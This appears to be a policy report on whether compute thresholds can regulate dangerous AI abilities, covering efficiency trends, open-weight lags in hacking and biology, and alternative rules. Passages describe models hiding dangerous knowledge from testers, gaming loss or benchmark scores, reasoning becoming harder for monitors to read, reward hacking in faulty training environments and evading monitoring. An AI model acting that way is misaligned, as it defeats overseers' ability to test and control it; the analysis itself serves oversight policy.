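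ESM3 designed a glowing protein whose sequence is only 58% identical to that of the nearest known one, and Evo 2 can predict whether some mutations are harmful. As a precaution, Arc trained Evo 2 without data on viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants, and EvolutionaryScale removed certain viral and toxin sequences from the training data for ESM3's open version. Arc found that Evo 2 performs poorly on the excluded viruses, but *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black et al., 2025) reported that further training could restore some of the missing ability. Evo 2's developers cannot prevent such training because the model's weights are public.

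A small AI tool designed for a sensitive task can be rated more hazardous than a large general one, because assessments of misuse potential are based on what a tool is for and how well it works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an assessment that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. Of 375 tools surveyed, only 3% had any safeguards.

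No published evidence showed that danger began at 10²³ operations, and the order gave no reason for the number. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* (Maug, O'Gara and Besiroglu, 2024) found that the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B had already used about six times that many operations in the summer before the order. Nobody had shown that model to be hazardous.

Later results suggest that the threshold was too high to be a floor for designing biological systems. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) used Evo 2 and its predecessor, Evo 1, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. Evo 1 has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion letters of DNA, which took roughly 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the order's threshold.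 The viruses are harmless to people, and specialists chose the template, retrained the models and tested the results. The experiment shows that a small model can help design a genome, but it doesn't show that such a model could give a layman a weapon.

The threshold made more sense as a filter. It would have brought ESM3 and Evo 2 to the government's attention with little burden, because few developers train biological models that large. It would have missed Evo 1 and most of the smaller specialised tools.

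### How soon an ability reaches one graphics card

Open-weight models like V4 Pro are too large for a home computer, so someone who wants to use one privately has to rent or buy several data-centre chips, which leaves a record with the supplier. They could run a smaller model on a gaming card without leaving such a record.

Epoch AI measured a delay of 6 to 12 months for such models in 2025 using general tests, but delays vary with the test, even for open-weight models of any size. On 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

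| What reached the earlier frontier | Test | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General scores (Raschka) | 3 months |
| Best open-weight models of 2026, on average | Epoch AI's capability index | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Separate hacking tasks (AISI) | 4 to 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking index (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models | Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
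| Models that fit on one gaming card | General tests (Epoch AI, 2025) | 6 to 12 months |

Nobody has published how long hacking ability takes to spread from frontier models to models that run on a single gaming card. In 2025, open-weight models of any size were about three months behind the frontier, and limiting them to one card added three to nine months. If the limit adds as much to GLM-5.3's lag of six or seven months, hacking ability like that of Mythos Preview would reach a gaming card after 9 to 16 months, between January and August 2027. This rough guess assumes that small models handle long attacks about as well as they handle exam questions, and that open-weight developers can reproduce the jump of April 2026 on their usual schedule.

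Training a small model can still take a lot of compute, so models that fit on a gaming graphics card are better evidence of who can use a capability than of how little training compute can produce it.

### From a test score to harm

AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the attack begins with the intruder already inside. A model that completes most of the steps there might fail against a well-run bank but succeed against a small hospital, since many real networks are poorly defended. The Hugging Face break-in shows that agents can attack a working company, but those agents had OpenAI's resources behind them, and METR found that about 700 of them took part.

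Defenders appear to be under pressure. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that governments no longer think they can keep strong hacking tools out of the wrong hands, and agrees with them. In October so many critical flaws came to light that some people called the month "Black October".

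In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) offers a best guess about the October events, which is that more people and resources are going into finding and fixing flaws. Lambert sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. A surge in disclosed flaws can mean that defenders are finding them first. Lambert also mentions a security incident at Binance, but cautions that the cryptocurrency industry's very long history of hacks makes it a poor guide to new harm.

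In biology, trials with people measure dangerous capabilities more directly than exams do. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 by asking small groups to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon, which experts then graded. People with only the internet averaged 25%, and people who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help novices, and released it with stronger safeguards.

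Producing a weapon takes much more than a plan. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks chosen to resemble steps in work with viruses. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference of one person. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the estimated improvement on a typical task was 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a very large effect for those models and novices, but not a moderate one.

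The trial's participants used models from the middle of 2025, and the best models of December 2026 are much stronger, including some that anyone can download. Somebody with laboratory training might also gain more than a novice. According to Bogaart and colleagues, biologists already use language models widely for reading the literature, writing and coding. Biologists now acknowledge using them almost as much as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

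Some people conclude that no current model is catastrophically dangerous. MIRI holds this view of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, defining catastrophe as an AI that humanity cannot control. No public evidence contradicts MIRI's view under that definition. Much ordinary research still requires people, even with the closed models. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work and concluded that they could not yet automate the organisation (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

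SB 53's definition is much easier to meet, at least in hacking. NotPetya, a 2017 attack by Russian military hackers, did about $10 billion of damage by the US government's estimate, ten times the amount in the law's definition, and the hackers had no language models. A model can contribute to a similar attack without surpassing human experts if it lets more people do what a few experts can already do. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and half a year without such an attack is weak evidence that it can't help with one.

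The table lists the lowest known training compute for each ability. The true minimum may be lower for any of them, because few developers publish their compute and few evaluators test small models for dangerous abilities.

| Ability | Lowest known training compute | Date | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability at the frontier | Under 10²⁶ FLOP (some Claude models) | 2026 | Good: the developer's own figure, but without a list of models |
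| Hacking tasks at the level of Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | April 2026 | Good: government tests, but the figure covers only pretraining |
| Hacking tasks at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 | About 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP (GLM-5.2) | June 2026 | Good for the ability, moderate for the compute |
| Turning published Firefox fixes into attacks | About 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP (GLM-5.3) | October 2026 | Good for the ability, weak for the compute |
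| Breaking into a real company | Unknown, possibly under 10²⁶ FLOP (OpenAI's agents) | July 2026 | Certain for the event, weak for the compute |
| Outscoring virologists on written questions | About 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP (o3) | April 2025 | Good for the score, moderate for the compute |
| Helping experts design working viruses of bacteria | About 10²² FLOP (Evo 1, used with Evo 2) | September 2025 | Good: laboratory tests, but no direct danger to people |
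| Enabling novices to do laboratory work with viruses | Not shown at any level | Trial in mid-2025 | Moderate: one trial, with models now out of date |
| Automating AI research without people | Not shown at any level | December 2026 | Weak: few public tests, and the strongest models are private |

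## How long a fixed threshold lasts and what could replace it

If the compute needed for a dangerous ability keeps falling, it will eventually drop below any fixed threshold. At the rates researchers have estimated, a threshold set at one hundredth of the compute at which the ability first appears would last one to four years. Several proposed replacements would still work if there is no floor, but mostly by detecting the ability early or limiting the damage, and few would stop the ability from spreading.

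### How many years a threshold lasts

Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with C FLOP, and the compute it requires then falls by a factor of g each year. The requirement reaches a threshold T after

log(C/T) / log(g) years

The table uses the threefold rate from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold, and Scher's headline figure of sixtyfold.

| First appearance and threshold | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
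|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ and 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 10²⁶ and 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 10²⁶ and 10²² FLOP | 8.4 years | 4 years | 2.2 years |

The rate matters much more than the exact threshold. Because the formula uses logarithms, halving T adds less than four months when the rate is tenfold a year, while lowering the rate from tenfold to threefold a year roughly doubles the time.

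The time a fixed threshold lasts is counted from when the ability first appears, which may be long before or after a law takes effect. Mythos Preview brought one of the largest jumps in hacking ability on record in April 2026, and Greenblatt speculates that it took around 10²⁷ FLOP. If that is right and the compute required falls tenfold a year, other developers could match it with 10²⁶ FLOP by April 2027. The American threshold would then no longer cover them, while the EU's would last a year longer.

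Developers who can learn from existing models may get there sooner. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's separate hacking tasks four months after Opus came out. If Nesov's guess about the Opus 4 models is right, Zhipu used about a tenth of the compute, and at the tenfold rate that reduction should take a year. Both compute figures are uncertain, so this is only weak evidence that the table's times are too long for such developers.

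The table may be too pessimistic at the low end. Experiments with runs of 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP found efficiency gains of only about 1.6-fold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold fall in the compute needed takes almost ten years. The last row is the least certain because nobody has measured whether gains are as slow for runs of 10²² FLOP.

The thresholds count operations, so cheaper chips don't change any of these figures, but they do let more developers afford to train a model just under the threshold. If chip performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP that costs $3 million today will cost about $600,000 in four years. This saving multiplies with any reduction in the compute needed for a given capability, so if that compute falls tenfold in a year, the cost falls about 15-fold.

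### Who gets the ability, and when

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of these falling costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017, but only $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that every developer gets a better model for the same money.

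They imagine three kinds of developer: large investors at the frontier, smaller companies, and individuals or academics. In this invented example, they have $300 million, $3 million and $30,000 respectively for a training run, and a new ability first costs $300 million. The table shows how long the two smaller groups wait before they can afford it if chips improve by 49% a year.

| Budget for one run | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
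|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 3.1 years | 1.7 years | 1 year |
| $30,000 | 6.2 years | 3.4 years | 2 years |

By the time the $3 million developer has the ability, the same gains have given the $300 million developer a hundred times as much effective compute as before. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect large investors to be the first to reach most new abilities, including dangerous ones. A government that watches these companies gets a warning and can prepare before the ability spreads.

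The warning comes only if somebody notices the ability. Developers don't find every ability in testing, and some may become apparent only once many people, including malicious ones, have the model. The leaders' advantage can also run out. By the early 2000s, programs could recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. Better models were hardly more useful after that, so everybody else could catch up. Hacking might have a similar ceiling if a model could find nearly every flaw in a piece of software.

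The simple version of the model assumes that budgets stay constant, that better methods reach everybody at once, and that developers can use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues point out that large companies have increased their spending faster than others and may keep their best methods secret, both of which lengthen their lead. Publishing a model's weights shortens the lead because it gives everyone the model's abilities immediately and irreversibly. Open-weight models were four to seven months behind on AISI's hacking tests, so someone with $30,000 to spend on running a model gets an ability years before they could train a model that has it.

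The prediction is also about the companies that spend the most on compute, and those companies may not have the biggest training runs. Anthropic advanced the frontier with runs below 10²⁶ FLOP, but according to Kaplan it needs a lot of compute for experiments and synthetic data. Even as a claim about companies, the prediction is doubtful in biology. Pilz and colleagues note that the protein-structure model AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed.

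### When monitoring compute stops working

In *The Closing Window*, published in August, Barnett (2026) asks what could make it impossible for a government to stop AI development if it decides to do so only later. The paper starts from MIRI's draft agreement and finds that a cap on training works under two conditions: dangerous models must need large clusters that inspectors can monitor, and any model people can train below the cap must be harmless.

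Barnett lists 15 developments that could break these conditions or make a cap politically impossible, and rates five as almost impossible to reverse. One is continued algorithmic progress, because governments can't make people forget a better method. The other four are a new training paradigm or much more powerful use of inference, and the development, the release, and the autonomous spread of a catastrophically dangerous model.

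Barnett gives the extreme case of a single consumer graphics card that could train a dangerous model, at which point governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible. A good gaming card does roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 3 × 10²¹ in a year of running non-stop. If we ignore the card's limited memory, a year on it would be enough to train an ability that first needed 10²⁶ FLOP after 9.4 years if the compute required falls threefold a year, 4.5 years if it falls tenfold, and 2.5 years if it falls sixtyfold. If cards of the same price also keep improving by 49% a year, these times fall to 6.9, 3.8 and 2.3 years.

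Monitoring could fail earlier if developers learn to split one training run among many small clusters, each below the size inspectors watch. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller clusters, or asking internet providers to look for traffic between clusters. Barnett thinks competent developers might be able to hide this traffic.

If a compute cap fails once and someone trains a dangerous model, the failure may be permanent. A frontier model can take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies of a model's weights on many machines. Even a company that had deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival government that it had done so.

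Barnett concludes that governments should act early, because there will be no visible sign when it becomes too late. The recommended steps are fairly cheap: tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor data centres, learning what companies' models can do, and starting talks between the United States and China. These steps would be useful under many policies, but if there is no floor, they only delay when small clusters become enough for dangerous capabilities.

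The paper also states that governments would need to restrict research to hold AI back for more than a few months. That is true only if the cap is close to the danger point, the amount of compute at which dangerous capabilities appear. A cap at a quarter of that amount lasts four months if the danger point falls sixtyfold a year, and 15 months if it falls threefold. A cap at a hundredth of it lasts at least a year at any of these rates.

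### Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵

The simplest response is to lower the threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, according to 机器之心. The main opponent is David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes an October post in which Sacks described a bill "written" by Anthropic that would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

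Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, arguing that 10²⁵ FLOP is far below the level of the leading models, which EconoTimes puts at about 10²⁷ FLOP (*David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Complying with safety rules has fixed costs that a rich laboratory can bear more easily than a startup, so the rules might protect Anthropic from competition.

McCandlish's disclosure a few days later undermines the first part of this. If most of the year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the frontier is much less than a hundred times 10²⁵. Training with 10²⁵ FLOP is also expensive for a startup today, costing about $30 million for the chips alone.

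Sacks's argument is stronger when applied to the future. At the current rate of improvement in chips, 10²⁵ FLOP will cost about $6 million in four years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Many of these will be ordinary by then. A revenue test like the one California uses for its heavier duties would exempt most startups, but it would also exempt a small laboratory with a dangerous model.

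Lowering the threshold tenfold keeps it useful for another year if the compute required for a given capability falls tenfold a year, and for about seven months if it falls sixtyfold. The change would bring more of Anthropic's models under American law, but probably not GLM-5.2, which used about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in pretraining. If there is no floor, legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold until it covered almost everyone who trains a model, and it would then be useless as a filter.

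### A threshold that follows the largest run

A regulator could instead cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would capture about 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, whereas the number of new models above a fixed threshold grows every year. A regulator can test 16 models properly, which addresses much of Sacks's complaint.

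With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the threshold would now be about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would cover the Opus 4 models if Nesov's guess is right, but not V4 Pro or GLM-5.2. A relative threshold also rises while the compute needed for any particular ability falls. Heim and Koessler put the growth of the largest runs at about fourfold a year. With the compute needed for an ability falling tenfold a year, that requirement shrinks 40-fold a year relative to the threshold. An ability that first appears in the largest run therefore needs less compute than the threshold after about seven and a half months. Under a fixed threshold that starts at the same level, this would take a year.

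A single wasteful training run could also distort the threshold. If a company trained a mediocre model with 10²⁸ FLOP, the threshold would jump to 10²⁷ and exempt most of the models that matter. Regulators could avoid this by basing the threshold on the average of several large runs, or by capping it.

A relative threshold does not need a compute floor if its only purpose is to find new abilities where they first appear. This works only if they first appear in the largest training runs, which is a less reliable assumption now that one leading company trains with much less compute than outsiders expected. A relative threshold also does not cover later models that reproduce those abilities in smaller runs.

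### Revising the number and counting more of the compute

The EU and California have both told officials to review their definitions. If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of g each year and a government updates its threshold every n years, each new threshold must be gⁿ times below the compute needed when it is set, or it will be out of date before the next update. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the threshold must start 10 times lower for yearly updates and 1,000 times lower for updates every three years. American legislators have kept their threshold at 10²⁶ for three years.

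A law could lower the threshold automatically, but nobody knows the right rate. Ho's range for the yearly fall in required compute is 2-fold to 50-fold. After three years, a threshold that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP would be about 10²⁵ FLOP at the slow end of that range and 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP at the fast end, which is about $2,400 worth of compute today. A regulator could avoid guessing the rate by finding the model that has the dangerous capability and used the least training compute, then setting the threshold just below that amount. But testers would have to find that model first, and by then other people might have it.

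Counting more of the compute behind each model would fix a different problem. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* lists distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training among the uses of compute that regulations often fail to count. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, has worked on a scheme for classifying this compute. One of its cases is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program that learned by playing against itself. A count that excluded those games would leave out most of the compute used to develop it.

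In the invented example of a student model that takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, counting the compute used for the teacher and its text raises the total 36-fold. If the required compute falls tenfold a year, the threshold lasts a little over a year and a half longer. This extension is available only once, because better methods will keep reducing the total even after the law counts all the compute.

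Without a compute floor, the two reforms can only keep the threshold useful as a filter for longer. They are still worth having, because a regulator with an outdated threshold or an incomplete count of compute misses even the models that a threshold could catch.

### Rules for companies instead of models

If companies that spend heavily usually reach new abilities first, a law could regulate them directly. It would have covered Anthropic whatever the size of each training run, along with any model that a large company uses only internally. It would also be harder to avoid, because dividing up a company is more difficult than replacing one large training run with several smaller steps.

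Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how supervision at this level might work. Each company would keep a database of all its computing work, measured in chip-hours, and publish the share that goes to each purpose. In their example, a company that now uses 66% of its compute for research to make models more capable would cut that share to 20% and use 51% to serve customers. They concede that companies could cheat a basic version of the scheme, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

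A test based on revenue would miss small developers such as Zhipu, whose open models are strong at hacking despite its modest compute budget. It would also miss a government laboratory or a new company with investors but no sales.

A fixed spending threshold would also let small developers do more each year. A developer who always spends just under it benefits from cheaper chips as well as better methods, so at the tenfold rate their effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. Like a relative threshold, a company rule can still be useful in a limited way if there is no floor, because it gives the government an early view of what the largest developers can do. It is probably better than a relative threshold for that purpose, because it doesn't depend on the size of any one run.

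### Testing for the abilities themselves

A capability test measures what a model can do, whether the developer used 10²⁶ FLOP or 10²², so it is the most direct way to address the lack of a compute floor. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's own proposal relies heavily on measurements of finished models, including a broad capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research.

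Heim and Koessler worried that a developer could lower a benchmark score without making the model weaker. Kaplan argues that this is hard with a broad index, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors are more likely to catch the lie. This argument is convincing for general ability, but less so for a single dangerous ability, such as knowledge of pathogens, which a company could hide from testers without losing many customers.

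Testing only what companies sell would also leave out their best models. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 6.9 points higher on its index than any model the company had released. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees and can test unreleased models. Anthropic has also proposed waiting some days after training a new frontier model before using it for capabilities research, which would give these evaluators time to work.

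Barnett doubts that anyone can turn test results into clear limits. Existing benchmarks often miss important abilities, and researchers have only begun to describe how a given ability would lead to a catastrophe. Testing also happens after training, when it may be impossible to verify that every copy of the model has been deleted.

Without a compute floor, the practical difficulty is that evaluators can work inside a few large companies but can't examine every model that somebody trains on rented chips. Regulators still need a first filter that is easy to apply, and compute could keep that role if they also test the most capable open-weight models regardless of size.

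### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki proposes that developers measure progress by loss, and hopes this will provide a scientific basis for slowing down together. As Kaplan describes the plan, each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

A loss limit has an advantage over a compute threshold because it still applies when methods improve. A company that finds a way to reach the limit with a hundredth of the compute still has to stop there. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers loss "directionally much better than just compute" because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from better efficiency. Pachocki's other reasons, according to 机器之心, are that loss sums up general ability in one number, doesn't max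 out as exam scores do, may be a sign of abilities that nobody has tested for, and is available before reinforcement learning begins.

Kaplan regards loss as an excellent research tool but gives three reasons against using it as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but permitted o3, the more capable model. This is a strong objection to a limit on loss alone, but Kaplan says Pachocki's plan also includes other measurements.

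Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for a low loss. They might change how the updates shrink at the end of training, add a second training objective, or use a text format that doesn't match the test. None of these changes has to weaken the finished model. An auditor with access to the weights could probably undo some of them, for example by completing the training schedule, but this would be slow and open to dispute.

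Kaplan's third objection is that a limit might make AI more dangerous, because companies would train smaller base models and apply much more reinforcement learning. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into that stage. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a mistake in one environment's rewards can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. 机器之心 reports that some recent incidents involved faulty environments. According to Lorica, Anthropic also raised the problem that companies could spend the waiting time looking for better training methods.

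OpenAI has the opposite worry, that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning see less. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had more control over its written reasoning than earlier models. Kaplan accepts this but replies that the models used as monitors will improve too. Neither company has shown which danger is greater.

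Losses from different companies are also hard to compare, although measuring them per byte, as Magic does, would help. Mowshowitz suggests that comparisons between models from the same company are the most useful at first, and a limit that each company applies to its own record would require only those comparisons.

The faster loss falls, the less time a loss limit gives people to prepare. OpenAI had an unreleased model at a loss of 0.732 in November, and it expects further transformative capabilities to begin at about 0.70. OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months at the recent pace that Cotra and Denain measured, or in almost a year and a half at the pace of 2022 to 2025.

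Loss limits therefore don't need a compute floor, at least for companies that accept the limits and let auditors check them. Small developers who never agreed to a limit could keep training, and any developer could add abilities after pretraining.

### Restricting research on better methods

Instead of moving the threshold, governments could try to slow or stop the fall in the compute that dangerous capabilities require. If restrictions on research reduced the yearly fall from tenfold to threefold, a hundredfold margin would last 4.2 years instead of 2. If they stopped progress entirely, the margin would last as long as the restrictions did.

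Barnett would prefer narrow restrictions on research that increases general capabilities. Inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret programme might attract attention. But researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections, and governments rarely let rivals look inside classified projects. If AI systems do the research, inspectors will learn much less from interviewing people.

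Other proposals restrict the compute that research uses. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition of capabilities research that is meant to work even when companies relabel their projects to avoid it. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let useful capabilities research go uncounted. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but it would leave the company no compute for safety research.

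They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This is hard to reconcile with the many pretraining innovations, including the transformer, that took little compute to discover. Still, cutting a company's research compute by two thirds would surely slow it down, though nobody has measured by how much.

Research restrictions would work even without an absolute floor, because they would keep the from-scratch floor from falling. They would have to be almost complete, since one published paper can lower that floor for everyone. They would also do little about the follower's floor, because people can already download strong models and improve them with widely known methods.

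### Preparing for the ability to spread

The remaining approach is to assume that the ability will become widely available and try to make it less harmful. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling the other things an attacker needs. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests, and governments can control some laboratory equipment. These measures work equally well whether an attacker uses a large model, a small one or a textbook.

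In computer security, the developers with the best models can look for flaws before others can exploit them. The four to seven months before open-weight models catch up are useful if defenders have access to the best models from the start. Some defences don't need AI. Browser companies, for instance, could deliver a security update to users before publishing the code that reveals the flaw, which would remove the head start that GLM-5.3 used against Firefox.

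Defence takes time and money. Hospitals and small firms often install updates late, and companies may have no commercial reason to protect them, so governments might have to pay. Some measures also require intrusive powers. An AI system that protects networks may need permission to act on them without human approval, and detecting AI-driven manipulation could mean reading private messages.

In some fields, a better model may not help the defender. For example, Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a much stronger protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weak one. They also warn about models that nobody can control. A responsible company can't safely use such a model for defence, and if it stops to make its models safer, less careful developers catch up. They think governments may have to prevent such dangerous capabilities from being developed or spreading at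 all, and should prepare the means in advance.
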